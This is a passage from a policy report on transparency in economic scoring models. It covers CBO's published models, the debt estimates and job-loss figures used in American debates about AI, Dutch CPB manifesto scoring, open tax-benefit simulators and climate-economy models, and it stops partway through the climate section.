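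CBO's explanations also tend to arrive late. The working paper on the economic effects of the 2025 reconciliation act came out seven months after the act passed. *How CBO Estimated the Effects of the 2025 Reconciliation Act* (Bart, Falk and Mok 2026), which covers the act's effect on how much people work, came out even later. Researchers can use such papers to prepare for the next bill, but members voting in July 2025 had neither.

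### Should Congress require openness?

The *CBO Show Your Work Act* (2025), or H.R. 724, would require CBO to publish every model it uses to estimate the effects of legislation and its routines for preparing data. For each estimate, CBO would also have to publish enough for outsiders to replicate the result from the same code and data. Supporters have introduced versions of the bill since 2017. Representative Warren Davidson and 32 co-sponsors, all Republicans, introduced this one in January 2025, and Congress Docket's page on the bill (2025) lists no action after its referral to the Budget Committee the same day. The bill covers only CBO, so JCT could keep its models closed even if it passed.

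CBO's main objection is the staff time and money required. It has about 270 staff, and Swagel asked Congress for $75.8 million for 2026, nearly 87% of it for pay and benefits. The office scores almost 700 bills a year and receives more requests than it can handle. Analysts revise many of its models constantly, and a model that works for the person who built it may need weeks of tidying before others can use it. This is a good argument against publishing a full replication package for every small bill, but a weaker one against publishing the models CBO uses repeatedly for the baseline and the largest laws. Critics have proposed starting with those models. The February releases suggest that the office can publish quite a lot once Congress presses it, although the work behind them may have taken months.

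CBO's confidential tax and health records are a harder problem. Sometimes CBO can't even publish its code, because users could use it to work backwards from the published projections to the private inputs. The bill would have CBO publish a description of any confidential data instead, including averages, standard deviations (a measure of spread) and correlations. Outsiders could then create an artificial dataset with the same statistics and run the code on it.

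That would expose many programming mistakes, but it would often fail to reproduce the score. Suppose ten households have an average income of $150,000 and a standard deviation of $300,000. Nine could earn $50,000 and one $1.05 million, or eight could earn nothing and two $750,000. A 10% tax on income above $1 million raises $5,000 from the first group and nothing from the second. Revenue from taxes on high incomes depends on a few people at the top, and the bill's statistics give little information about them. Giving independent researchers more access to the tax data, as CBO has suggested Congress do, would help replication more.

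The remaining worry is that members would game the models by writing bills to suit them. They already do this to some extent. Congressional staff ask for new estimates after small changes in wording, and CBO gives committees confidential early figures so that they can revise their drafts. Publishing the models would give the minority party and outside groups some of the same ability to test drafts, and a better chance of noticing when a drafter has exploited a weak assumption. It would also make weak assumptions easier to exploit, so the net effect depends on whether anyone checks bills for this.

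The largest manoeuvres of 2025 required no access to code, because anyone who could read the budget rules could see the opportunities. One was switching the baseline, and another was setting tax breaks to expire early, such as those for tips and overtime, which end after 2028. CRFB estimates that making all the law's temporary measures permanent would raise its conventional cost through 2034 from $4.1 trillion to more than $5.6 trillion.

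The two strongest objections hardly apply to the public models of AI. GATE and the Explorer use published estimates and survey data rather than tax returns, and no committee is waiting for Epoch AI or Anthropic to score a bill. The two organizations would therefore face fewer obstacles to publishing their code than CBO does.

### What changed after the releases

The releases were a natural experiment, a change that researchers did not arrange but can study as if they had. The experiment is weak because CBO chose which models to publish and released them months after the year's biggest dispute over scores had ended. JCT is the closest thing to a comparison group, since it works for the same Congress and published nothing similar.

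The critics' complaints did become more specific. Before February, they mainly complained that CBO published almost nothing. *A Good Start* instead asks how the tariff model's output feeds into the wider budget projections, and when JCT will follow. This improves the argument over transparency, but not yet the argument over any bill. To see whether openness also improves debate over bills, one could compare debates on tariffs, where members can now consult a public model, with debates on income tax, where they cannot. If openness helps, members should name particular assumptions more often when they argue about tariffs.

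It is unclear whether outsiders have found errors. CBO corrected its February 2026 budget outlook or the data files behind it four times by late March, but it didn't say in its notes who spotted the mistakes. The corrections were to the report and its spreadsheets, not the code on GitHub. In 2025 outside experts commented on drafts of 11 reports and working papers, but CBO chose what to show them, whereas anybody can look at public code. Users can report problems publicly on GitHub, so a researcher could count how many of those reports came from outside CBO and how many led to a fix.

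At least one group, the Budget Lab at Yale, has used the code. It built on CBO's model of taxes on capital income to make an open-source model that simulates how policy changes would affect revenue and tax burdens. Smucker cited this work when asking why CBO didn't publish everything. The example is encouraging but limited, because it involves a team of specialists and one component that CBO had posted before the 2026 releases.

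## The numbers legislators have used in debates about AI

In 2024 the House Budget Committee commissioned CBO's first report on AI, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential Effects on the Economy* (2024). The report is qualitative and describes how AI could affect growth, wages, inequality and the federal budget. CBO wrote that it was uncertain whether AI would raise or lower federal revenue and spending, by how much, and when.

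The House Budget Committee (2024) announced CBO's report with a selection of quotations. Most of the quotations about the budget were hopeful, saying that AI might help the tax service with audits and might reduce fraud in Medicare, Medicaid and Social Security. The committee concluded that it had taken a bold step towards using technology to cut the deficit. Five weeks later it cited the report again while promoting the new Department of Government Efficiency, though it added that much research remained to be done. CBO had left open whether AI would raise or lower the deficit. A report without an overall estimate is easy to quote selectively, because critics have no total to compare with the chosen passages.

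### A tenth of a percentage point

In February 2026, CBO included an estimate of AI's economic effect in the baseline against which it scores bills. That estimate depends on how CBO forecasts productivity. *CBO's Economic Forecast* (Betz 2025) explains that the office starts with a weighted average of the past 25 years of growth in total factor productivity, then adds the effects of anything that departs significantly from those years. The average already includes the spread of broadband and smartphones, so under this method an adjustment for AI should cover only what AI adds beyond the usual flow of new technology.

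CBO's adjustment for AI is 0.1 percentage points a year over the coming decade for businesses outside farming, which make up about three quarters of the economy. After ten years that comes to about 1% in those businesses and 0.75% across the whole economy, before counting any extra investment. Acemoglu's estimate was 0.66%, Arnon's 1.5%, and Aghion and Bunel's 6.8%. CBO (2026) aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes, yet its figure for AI is close to the lowest of these estimates. CBO also completed the forecast in early December 2025, before a year of rapid progress in AI. Douglas Elmendorf, who ran CBO from 2009 to 2015, told the news service The Center Square in July 2026 that he would now assume a bigger boost, though he doubted that anybody could know the true number.

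The Trump administration had argued that AI would justify lower interest rates by letting the economy grow faster, and Kevin Warsh, its nominee to lead the Federal Reserve, had adopted the argument. Lawder and Cowan reported that CBO's small estimate of AI's effect on growth undercut it. According to AEI, a conservative think tank, the administration expected growth of 3.0% a year and CBO expected 1.8%. The difference is twelve times the boost CBO expects from AI.

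Others thought CBO had assumed too much. Huxiu's *美国生产率增长非AI驱动，财政决策或存万亿级债务风险* (2026) summarises a study by Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. American labour productivity grew by 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown by 2.4% a year since 2022. Luck attributes the faster growth to firms shedding workers they had kept during the pandemic, and found that six measures of how far AI had spread through each industry explained none of the pickup. Federal Reserve economists also think AI's contribution has been small so far.

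Luck estimates that each 0.1 points of productivity growth changes ten-year deficits by about $300 billion. By that estimate, CBO's assumption about AI is worth about a tenth of what CBO expects tariffs to save. Luck also warns of up to $2.2 trillion in extra borrowing if the recent pickup in productivity growth fades. At the same rate, that would take a slowdown of about 0.7 points, so most of the $2.2 trillion does not come from the AI assumption.

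By coincidence, the same number appeared that month with the opposite sign. Bove (2026), in *AI could wipe $2.2 trillion off the national debt*, reported an estimate that AI could reduce the debt by that amount, before accounting for savings lost to longer lives, a shrinking workforce and a possible AI arms race.

### How a scenario became an AI forecast

The more hopeful figure in these debates comes from CBO's *The Long-Term Budget Outlook Under Alternative Scenarios* (May 2025), which was not mainly about AI. The report projected that federal debt would rise from 100% of GDP to 156% by 2055, and estimated how eight changes would alter that path. If productivity grew 0.5 percentage points a year faster than projected, debt would reach only 113%. If interest rates rose by an extra 0.05 percentage points each year, it would pass 200%.

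CBO did not attribute the faster growth to AI alone, but investors and officials soon read it that way, according to *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?*, a Financial Times column republished in The Irish Times. The investment firm Apollo suggested that AI could solve the American fiscal problem, and the columnist wrote that the White House economic team believed in the optimistic projection. The column itself calls the projection CBO's "upbeat AI scenario". Investors and officials were treating a hypothetical scenario almost as a CBO forecast. Nine months later, CBO's actual assumption about AI was a fifth as large and covered ten years instead of thirty.

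People can run a ten-year version of this exercise themselves. CBO publishes a workbook in which users can change productivity growth, labour force growth, interest rates and inflation, and see how the budget changes relative to CBO's January 2025 projections. Gaudette and Moller (2026), in *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget?*, used it for Third Way, a centre-left think tank. They entered Arnon's projected path for productivity and found that AI would reduce federal debt by about $435 billion by 2035. They concluded that AI would help a little and that Congress still faced hard choices.

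Their memo gives two figures for the reduction in the 2035 deficit: 0.3% of GDP in the main text and 0.1% in an endnote. Readers can rerun the calculation to find out which is right, because the workbook and Arnon's path are both public. Anyone who applies the method to CBO's newer projections without first subtracting the 0.1 points that CBO now includes will count part of AI's effect twice.

The workbook has no setting for who receives the extra income, which for AI may matter as much as the growth. Gaudette and Moller report results from the Budget Lab at Yale that begin to address this problem. Using the expert forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected, the Budget Lab estimated that AI would cut the 2035 deficit by 1.6% of GDP. When it accounted for people leaving the workforce and some spending on displaced workers, the estimated reduction fell to 0.8% of GDP.

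None of the estimates traced here came from GATE or the Explorer. The Explorer came out after most of these debates. GATE doesn't model wages, unemployment or government debt, so it could not have produced the numbers lawmakers were quoting.

### Four scenarios for the federal debt

*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) gives the fullest account of what AI could do to the budget. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner start from CBO's projections, which already include 0.1 percentage points for AI, and add larger effects. They attach no probabilities to the results.

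| Scenario | Extra productivity growth a year | Fall in number of workers | Who gets the extra income | Federal debt in 2056, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO's baseline | None | None | Not applicable | 175 |
| Everyone gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | 136 |
| Inequality rises | 0.5 points | None | The richest fifth | 126 |
| Jobs go and new ones appear | 0.5 points | 2% | The richest fifth | 126 |
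| Capital wins | 1 point | 6% | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | 126 |

Dynan and colleagues warn against concluding from the last column that AI makes the debt manageable even if it goes badly for workers. Their warning is based on how growth reduces the debt in these projections.

When everyone gains, debt is 39 points lower than in the baseline. Higher tax revenue accounts for only 2 of those points. Another 7 come from the combined effect of a larger economy and higher interest rates on existing debt. The remaining 30 come from government spending that grows more slowly than the economy. For example, retirees' Social Security benefits rise with prices, so if wages surge, pensioners fall behind workers. The budgets that Congress sets each year, such as those for defence, research and transport, fall from 6.1% to 4.5% of GDP.

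So the projected improvement happens only if Congress lets pensions and public services fall well behind private incomes for thirty years. The historical record suggests it would not. Federal revenue and annually budgeted non-defence spending have shown no trend relative to GDP for six decades, and defence spending has shown none for three. Dynan and colleagues therefore call the gain "at least partly illusory". The objection is stronger for CBO's 113%, because CBO assumed that these annual budgets would not respond to faster growth at all.

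Elmendorf told The Center Square that AI growth could improve the budget "if no actions are taken to respond to the disruptions", but that he neither expected nor recommended inaction. In the worst case, about 10 million people who would otherwise have jobs would be out of work. The 126% figure assumes that Congress would spend nothing on them, which would be an extreme policy.

The worst case also depends heavily on the tax rate for AI's capital income. AI adds twice as much to productivity growth as in the other scenarios, but debt doesn't fall much further because all the extra income goes to capital, which the government taxes lightly. Dynan and colleagues assumed that half of AI's capital income would come from new investment taxed at about 10%, and half from existing assets and unusually high profits taxed at 28%. They lowered the resulting average of 19% to 15% to allow for tax evasion.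 If workers in the richest fifth shared in the gains and the income faced that group's average tax rate of 25.9%, debt would be 94 points below the baseline instead of 49.

A rough interpolation between those two results shows how much the outcome depends on the evasion adjustment. At 19% instead of 15%, the reduction would be about 65 points, and debt would end up near 110% of GDP. The three scenarios that end at 126% do so partly by coincidence, and a legislator can't tell from the debt figure alone whether AI has put 10 million people out of work or none.

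Dynan and colleagues suggest that Congress act before it knows which scenario will occur, for example by passing a law that automatically starts aid for displaced workers once unemployment stays above a set level. Because this trigger would use a published statistic instead of a model's estimate of job losses, there would be fewer assumptions to dispute and fewer ways to manipulate the result.

### Nearly 100 million jobs

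In October 2025, staff for Senator Bernie Sanders, the senior minority member of the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee, estimated that AI and automation could replace 97 million American jobs within ten years (Senate HELP Committee, *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*, 2025). That is more than half of the country's labour force of about 170 million.

The staff started with a government database that lists the tasks in each occupation. They asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to rate how much of each of 15,638 tasks AI and machines would be able to do within ten years: none, part, all with a person involved, or all alone. The staff combined the ratings into a score for each occupation, counting core tasks double. They turned the score into a percentage of workers displaced, multiplied that by the number of people in the occupation in 2023, and added up the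 results.

The weak step in the calculation is the one from tasks to jobs. If AI takes over half of every accountant's work, firms need half as many accountants to do the same amount of accounting, but they need just as many as before if lower prices attract twice as many clients. The calculation also leaves out whether automation would be worth paying for. Acemoglu thought it would be for 23% of the tasks AI could affect, and Aghion and Bunel thought 50%. Multiplying 97 million by those shares gives 22 million or 49 million jobs, before counting any new ones.

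The staff also don't give the formula that turned scores into lost jobs. The formula matters because they based their ratings on the work of Eloundou and colleagues, whose middle category Acemoglu and Arnon interpreted very differently from each other. In the staff's formula, a task that AI can partly do might count as a quarter of a job, half of one or none. An outsider could download the same task list and employment figures and ask a model for new ratings, but could not reproduce the 97 million figure without guessing the formula. The results, such as 3,310,372 fast food and counter workers, are also far too exact for such a loose method.

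The staff acknowledged some of this. They wrote that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and called the result one potential future, in which companies push ahead aggressively. These cautions had little effect on how Sen. Bernie Sanders presented the number. His office announced it in *Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*, and he published an op-ed with Fox News the same day. He also feared that the figure "may be an underestimate", according to Information for Practice's *As big tech oligarchs wage war on workers* (2025). Axios reported near the top of *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds* (2025) that the analysis came from ChatGPT.

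The estimate seems to have had little effect on the policies recommended alongside it. The staff's recommendations included a 32-hour week, a tax on robots, seats for workers on company boards and guaranteed pensions. Sanders had already introduced a bill on pensions, and none of the proposals would need to change in size if the true figure were 10 million.

A legislator drafting aid for displaced workers needs to know how many people will be looking for work at any given time. Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for people who lost jobs to foreign trade, gives a rough idea of the cost. According to The Center Square, Congress gave it $633.6 million in 2021, when it served 107,454 workers, or about $5,900 each. At that price, helping the 3 million people displaced in the milder job-loss scenario of Dynan and colleagues would cost about $18 billion a year, and helping the 10 million in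 the worst case would cost about $60 billion. The 97 million figure can't be used in this calculation because it adds up ten years of replaced jobs without subtracting the people who find new ones.

### Counting layoffs instead

Some lawmakers have used counts of layoffs instead of projections. In a report on AI and jobs, Rep. Foushee's office (2025) cited 153,074 job cuts recorded by the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas in October 2025, nearly three times the September figure. Those cuts had many causes, and the total does not show how many were due to AI.

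The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act is meant to fill that gap by requiring companies to report layoffs related to AI. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, sponsored it. In July 2026 The Center Square reported that the bill had been stuck in the HELP Committee since November 2025.

Elmendorf favours collecting more data but doubts that anyone can reliably tell which layoffs AI caused. Firms could also have reasons to give misleading answers. A company that cut staff because sales were falling might prefer to credit AI, and one worried about its reputation might blame falling sales for layoffs that AI caused.

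Why a worker was laid off matters less to economic modelers than what the worker does next. Records that followed laid-off office workers into their next jobs would help test the Explorer's assumptions about how hard it is to change occupation.

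## Dutch election scoring and open tax-benefit simulators

While American legislators choose when to quote a score and which part of it to use, Dutch voters get official estimates for many parties at once, a few weeks before they vote. The estimates come from CPB, the Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis, which is funded by the government but controls the content of its own work.

In *Evaluating election platforms*, CPB economists Bos and Teulings (2011) trace the idea to 1972, when an economics journal put policy questions to the major parties. Its editors complained that parties won votes with vague promises. In 1986 the three largest parties asked CPB to work out the consequences of their manifestos. CPB published the results only after the election, so voters could first use such results in 1989.

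### From manifesto to numbers

CPB's *Keuzes in Kaart 2027-2030* (2025), the twelfth edition, appeared before the election of 29 October 2025 and covers ten parties. Each party submits a list of measures, and CPB scores that list instead of the party's manifesto. CPB staff help turn intentions into specific rates and rules. With some exceptions for climate rules, they accept only measures that the national government can take itself and that change the budget by at least €200 million.

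CPB first estimates what each measure would cost or raise, allowing for direct changes in behaviour. The party sees these figures and may make limited changes. CPB then runs the whole package through its models, and the party can adjust it once more. These exchanges stay confidential. When CPB asks a ministry for help with a measure, it doesn't say which party proposed it.

Saffier, a model of the Dutch economy, calculates the effects on growth, wages and prices, and how those effects change the budget. Mimosi applies tax and benefit rules to individual households to estimate purchasing power. Other models cover housing, employment and long-run debt.

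The published report lists every measure with its amount. GroenLinks-PvdA, the main left-wing alliance, would raise the minimum wage by 5.7% and benefits along with it, at a cost of €5.3 billion, and save €8.4 billion by abolishing a health insurance allowance. CPB also prints arrows for nine indicators. For the 2030 budget balance, a change of less than 0.3% of GDP counts as no change, a larger one gets one arrow, and one of 0.8% or more gets two. The arrows avoid false precision, but two parties on either side of a threshold can look more different than they are.

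CPB says its results are not forecasts, because they assume that the tax office and other agencies can carry out every plan within four years, which CPB calls unrealistic. It sees the results' value in comparing parties. An error that affects all parties equally cancels out in a comparison, but an error about one type of policy does not. For example, a model of AI that assumed laid-off workers found new jobs within weeks would undervalue every plan to support them, and comparing the parties would not reveal the mistake.

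### Who takes part

Participation is voluntary, but Bos and Teulings thought that parties would feel obliged to join because voters would take a refusal as a sign of unsound plans. The small Christian party SGP was reluctant until its direct rival, the ChristenUnie, decided to take part. Their argument fitted the facts for a long time. According to *Evaluatie Keuzes in Kaart 2022-2025* (Overvest, Meijerink and Messelink, 2022), CPB's own review of the exercise, the participants held at least 81% of the seats in parliament in every edition up to 2021. The last two shares in the table are calculated from the results of the preceding elections.

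| Election | Parties scored | Their share of seats before the election |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 9 | 99% |
| 2012 | 10 | 99% |
| 2017 | 11 | 89% |
| 2021 | 10 | 82% |
| 2023 | 8 | 69% |
| 2025 | 10 | 66% |

Seven parties declined to have the CPB score their manifestos in 2023, among them the far-right PVV, the Socialist Party and two newcomers, NSC and the farmers' party BBB. Some critics called the models "neo liberal" and said they looked only at money, according to DutchNews.nl's *CPB analyses eight election manifestos, public finances stable* (2023). Vrij Nederland's *Onderhandelen kost geld (en dus ligt de formatie stil)* (2024) reported that BBB's Mona Keijzer called the exercise a ridiculous simplification of reality.

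NSC and BBB joined in 2025, but the PVV, which led the polls, stayed out. The other four parties that declined in 2023 are also missing from the 2025 report. The PVV took part in 2010 and appears among the participants in CPB's *Charted Choices 2013-2017* (2012), although DutchNews.nl's *How do Dutch political parties aim to boost spending on defence?* (2025) reported that the party had always refused.

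Bos and Teulings expected a party without a score to be a less attractive coalition partner, and thought the PVV's success in 2010 would have been unlikely if it hadn't been scored. In 2023 the PVV won the most seats without a score. It then negotiated a government with three other parties, two of which had also declined to be scored. Vrij Nederland linked the slow talks about money to the missing scores. Refusing a score didn't keep these parties out of power, though it may have made the bargaining harder.

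### Politicians, journalists and voters

During the 2025 campaign, CPB found that the plans of the VVD, a right-wing liberal party, would raise poverty from 2.8% of the population to 3.5% by 2030. The plans included a two-year freeze on social security benefits. VVD member of parliament Eric van der Burg conceded the finding and replied, "We are making different choices" (DutchNews.nl, 2025). This is close to the kind of debate supporters of open models hope for, since an opponent pointed to a consequence and the party defended the choice behind it.

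Frans Timmermans of GroenLinks-PvdA also used the same finding to attack the VVD on television, according to Jaspers (2025) in *Politieke partijen zwelgen in de schijnwerkelijkheid van het Centraal Planbureau*, an opinion article hostile to the exercise. Timmermans criticised the VVD for pushing more than 150,000 people into poverty, while his own plans would lift 170,000 out of it. According to CPB, neither number is a forecast, but talk show viewers can easily miss that.

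Journalists use the report to prepare questions. At an event that CPB (2019) described, Frank Hendrickx of the newspaper de Volkskrant said he had learned from it that a flat tax greatly affects income inequality, and that he now asks parties that favour one whether they accept this. Few voters read the report. Bos and Teulings wrote that most would not spend a minute on it, and interviewees told Overvest and colleagues that the text was for enthusiasts. The 2021 edition also came out after the televised debates had begun.

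There is little direct evidence about how the scores affect votes. Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz's *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Voting Advice Applications* combined 22 studies, with 73,673 participants, of applications that ask people for their opinions and show which parties agree with them. Users were more likely to report voting, and the applications affected which party they chose. The gain in knowledge was small, and the margin of error included zero. These applications deal with opinions, not economic consequences, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests a tool can affect votes without teaching people much.

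The evidence on manifestos is also incomplete. CPB publishes studies of possible policies between elections, and more than a third of the roughly 550 measures in them appeared in the 2021 scores. Parties evidently draw on these studies, though they might have proposed many of the same measures anyway. Overvest and colleagues found that parties valued having to make their plans concrete. But all seven parties that agreed to an interview had taken part in the scoring, so the review doesn't include the views of parties that refused to take part.

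In the thesis *Van woord tot akkoord*, Wimar Bolhuis of Leiden University compared scored plans with the agreements that coalitions later signed between 1986 and 2017. Negotiators mostly kept to the direction of their plans, according to Nextens, a tax publisher. But parties on average spent €3 billion more than they had planned, and promised tax cuts often disappeared. The study can't show whether scoring made the plans more honest, because that would require comparing them with similar unscored manifestos.

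### Plans written for the model

Congressional drafters adjust bills to improve their scores, and Dutch parties do much the same with their lists of measures. According to Overvest and colleagues, CPB replies that tailoring a plan to a good model produces a better plan. They say tailoring does harm only when a party exploits something unrealistic in the model, so CPB checks for implausible results and repairs weak spots. This reply works for small changes to existing policy but is less convincing for large ones, since CPB itself says that its models, mostly calibrated on past data, become less reliable the further a package departs from current policy.

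Bos and Teulings illustrate the problem with school classes. Most research suggested that making classes smaller costs more than it is worth, so a model built on that research would give larger classes a better score. It could not properly score a party's proposal for classes of a thousand pupils, because the research covers only modest changes. A model of AI could favour extreme plans in the same way, since no country has tried retraining a large part of its office workforce.

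CPB publishes its methods in advance despite the risk of gaming, because parties would otherwise have to guess which proposals will score well. It keeps each party's proposals secret from the others, so a party that finds a better policy can benefit from it.

Some parties also submit measures they don't support, or leave out ones they do. Overvest and colleagues answer that party members and journalists can notice the difference. That check works better for a prominent tax than for a minor measure among the 1,457 that CPB scored in 2021.

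### Benefits without a number

In the 2021 edition, CPB counted spending on schools and science as a cost but left out its possible benefits. It had tried to account for them in 2010 by sorting education policies by whether research found them promising and estimating their effect on long-run growth. In 2025 it included benefits again, using arrows to show that four parties' education plans would raise human capital (people's skills and knowledge) and the VVD's would lower it. Erasmus Magazine's *New CPB analysis a step forward for education and research* (2025) quotes the chair of the Dutch universities' association welcoming the change, but notes that students' personal development and education's contribution to democracy are still left out.

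A related complaint, made in the Wynia's Week opinion article *De zwakke rekenmeesters van het CPB helpen GroenLinks-PvdA*, is that CPB gives every party the same underlying growth trend, whatever effect its policies would have on growth. If a party proposed subsidies to speed up the use of AI, its score would include their cost but no credit for faster long-run growth. CPB has a reasonable defence, since any credit would depend on a number that nobody knows, and the most optimistic party would gain most.

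CPB's purchasing power figures have gaps too. They generally leave out taxes on wealth and business owners' income, and they ignore the direct effect of subsidies on households. If a party taxed the owners of AI companies to support displaced workers, the figures would show the support but generally not the tax that funded it.

### From a rule in code to a national total

Mimosi is a microsimulation model, which applies the tax and benefit rules to each household in a sample and adds up the results. Citizens cannot submit their own plans to CPB, but open microsimulation models let anyone try a reform. OpenFisca, the French calculator described earlier, stores each legal rule as a short formula and keeps the rates and thresholds separately, with the dates on which they apply. PolicyEngine, a non-profit founded in 2021, adapted OpenFisca's software for Britain and the United States. It added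 samples of households and a web page where people can change the rules without writing code. PolicyEngine publishes its code under a licence that lets others alter it, so it meets more of the definition of an open model than GATE or the Explorer.

The American child tax credit shows how the method works. In 2025 the credit was worth up to $2,200 per child. It first cancels a family's income tax, and the government pays out part of whatever is left:

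amount paid out = the smallest of (unused credit; $1,700; 15% of earnings above $2,500)

Suppose a bill raises the credit to $3,000 and changes nothing else. A user changes only that number in the code, and the program calculates every household's taxes under the old and new rules. The table shows this calculation for three single parents with one child each. Each family in a sample stands for many similar families, and the numbers in the sixth column are invented.

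| Earnings | Income tax before credits | Credit now | Credit under the bill | Gain | Families represented | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $0 | $1,700 | $1,700 | $0 | 1,500 | $0 |
| $30,000 | $637.50 | $2,200 | $2,337.50 | $137.50 | 1,200 | $165,000 |
| $40,000 | $1,637.50 | $2,200 | $3,000 | $800 | 1,000 | $800,000 |

The total cost is $965,000. Multiplying the $800 increase by all 3,700 families would give $2.96 million, about three times the actual cost. The table also shows that the poorest parent gains nothing, because that family pays no income tax and already receives the maximum payment. A legislator could easily miss this when reading the bill but would see it within seconds in a simulator. A real model repeats the calculation for tens of thousands of households and many more taxes and benefits.

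French legislators already have such a tool in LexImpact, which the National Assembly built on OpenFisca. Assembly members can change income tax rates and see the effects on example households and the budget. Mes Aides, a French government website, also used OpenFisca's rules to tell people which benefits they could claim.

### How far to trust the totals

PolicyEngine's developers compare its American tax results with those of TAXSIM, a tax calculator that the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private research organisation, has maintained for decades. If the two differ for a family, one of them contains a mistake or the programmers read the law differently. The comparison is therefore a good test of the rules, but it doesn't test the household sample. The $965,000 could be badly wrong even if both calculators agreed on all three parents above, because the calculators don't determine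 how many families each parent represents.

Those numbers usually start from household surveys, in which people under-report benefits and the very rich rarely appear. PolicyEngine combines survey answers with tax data and adjusts the weights until the totals match official statistics. This helps most where an official total exists. The weakness matters for AI because much of the extra income from it may go to owners of capital, whom surveys cover worst.

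Keeping the rules current takes constant work. The reconciliation act of July 2025 raised the child credit from $2,000 to $2,200 and increased the standard deduction, the amount of income exempt from tax, from the start of that year. A calculator without these changes would have understated the after-tax income of the parent earning $40,000 by $322.50.

### When the job disappears

The standard calculation, like CPB's purchasing power figures, assumes that everyone keeps the same job at the same pay. Bos and Teulings say that this leaves out something important, since losing a job affects people far more than a small change in tax rates. The assumption is tolerable for most tax bills, but it excludes the job losses that a study of AI displacement is meant to examine.

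A user can still change one household's earnings in the same software and see what happens to that household. Suppose the parent on $40,000 loses the job halfway through a year, receives unemployment benefits at half pay for 26 weeks and then finds no work. The table applies the 2025 federal rules to all three years and leaves out state taxes, food stamps and other help. The tax credits include the earned income tax credit, a payment for low-paid workers.

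| | Year before | Year of the layoff | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | $40,000 | $20,000 | $0 |
| Unemployment benefits | $0 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Payroll tax | −$3,060 | −$1,530 | $0 |
| Tax credits minus income tax | $2,230 | $4,828 | $0 |
| **Income after tax** | **$39,170** | **$33,298** | **$0** |

In the year of the layoff, wages fall by half but income falls by only 15%, because benefits replace some pay and the credits grow. A year later the family loses both the benefits and the credits, since both credits require earnings. A bill that paid the full child credit to parents without earnings would help the family that year, when it needs help most, but a bill that only made the credit larger would not.

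To estimate national totals, a modeller would have to decide which people in the sample lose their jobs. Surveys record occupations, so the modeller could assign each worker a risk of job loss based on ratings of what AI can do, but that repeats the weak step in the Senate staff's estimate of 97 million jobs. The modeller would also need to estimate how long people stay out of work, what their next job pays and which of them claim unemployment benefits. An economic model such as the Explorer could supply estimates of the gains, which are higher pay for some workers and higher profits for shareholders.

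Much of the method already exists. During the COVID-19 pandemic, European researchers used tax-benefit models to move simulated workers from their jobs to furlough schemes or unemployment benefits, and measured how much of their income governments replaced. Statistics soon showed which industries had stopped work, an advantage that nobody studying AI has. Of the deficit estimates in the American debate about AI, the Budget Lab at Yale's comes closest to this method, because it accounts for people leaving the workforce and for some spending on them. But a deficit figure doesn't show which families would run out of support, or when.

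## Open climate-economy models and the social cost of carbon

Opposing sides have run the same economic models for longer in climate policy than in any other policy area. In 2010 the US government began using three models to estimate the social cost of carbon, which is the harm in dollars that one extra tonne of carbon dioxide does over the following centuries. Critics obtained two of the models and ran them with different assumptions. Since then the official figure for a tonne emitted in 2020 has ranged from $1 to $190, and the government has had no official figure since 2025.

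### From a tonne to a dollar figure

The three models are DICE, by the Yale economist William Nordhaus; FUND, by Richard Tol; and PAGE, which Chris Hope built for European decision-makers. All date from the early 1990s. Like GATE, they are integrated assessment models, but they link the economy to the climate instead of to AI development.

*Social Cost of Carbon* (2020), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the calculation. Analysts project future emissions from population, economic growth and technology. They run the model on that path, then run it again with a little more carbon dioxide, typically one tonne. The extra gas raises the concentration in the atmosphere and therefore the temperature, which causes damage. The social cost is the difference in damage between the two runs, converted into today's money. The official runs continued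 to 2300.

Two of these steps are especially uncertain. One is climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. The other is the damage function, a formula that turns warming into lost output. In DICE it has this form, where T is the warming in degrees:

share of output left = 1 ÷ (1 + aT + bT²)

If a is zero and b is 0.0025, both invented values, warming of 2.5°C costs 1.5% of output and 5°C costs 5.9%. If the last term is instead 0.001T³, warming of 2.5°C still costs 1.5%, but 5°C costs 11.1%. The two formulas differ by less than 0.2% of output at 1°C, so it is hard to tell them apart using evidence from the warming so far.

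FUND adds up effects by sector and can include benefits, such as better crop growth from extra carbon dioxide. *National social cost of carbon* (2025) presents a version for 198 countries. Its results depend heavily on the damage formulas and on how people value the future.

### Discounting by hand

Most of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide comes decades or centuries later, and economists count a dollar of future damage as less than a dollar today. At a discount rate of 3%, $1,000 of damage in a hundred years counts as $52 today, because $52 invested now at 3% a year would grow to $1,000 by then. At 7%, the same damage counts as about $1.15.

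| Discount rate | $1,000 of damage in 50 years | $1,000 of damage in 100 years | DICE's cost of a tonne emitted in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $372 | $138 | not reported |
| 2.5% | $291 | $85 | $56.92 |
| 3% | $228 | $52 | $37.79 |
| 5% | $87 | $7.60 | $12.10 |
| 7% | $34 | $1.15 | $5.87 |

The last column comes from congressional testimony by Dayaratna, a statistician at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Raising the discount rate from 3% to 7% makes the present value of damage a century away 45 times smaller, but it makes DICE's figure only about six times smaller, because some of the damage arrives much sooner. The figure falls about as much as it would if all the damage came 50 years after the emission.

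Economists disagree about which discount rate is right, and more data may not settle it. Some use the rates people accept in financial markets. Others argue that a person born in 2120 matters as much as one alive now, which leads to a very low rate. Metcalf and Stock (2015), in *The Role of Integrated Assessment Models in Climate Policy*, describe these approaches as different philosophies and doubt that the debate will end soon.

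### How the official figure changed

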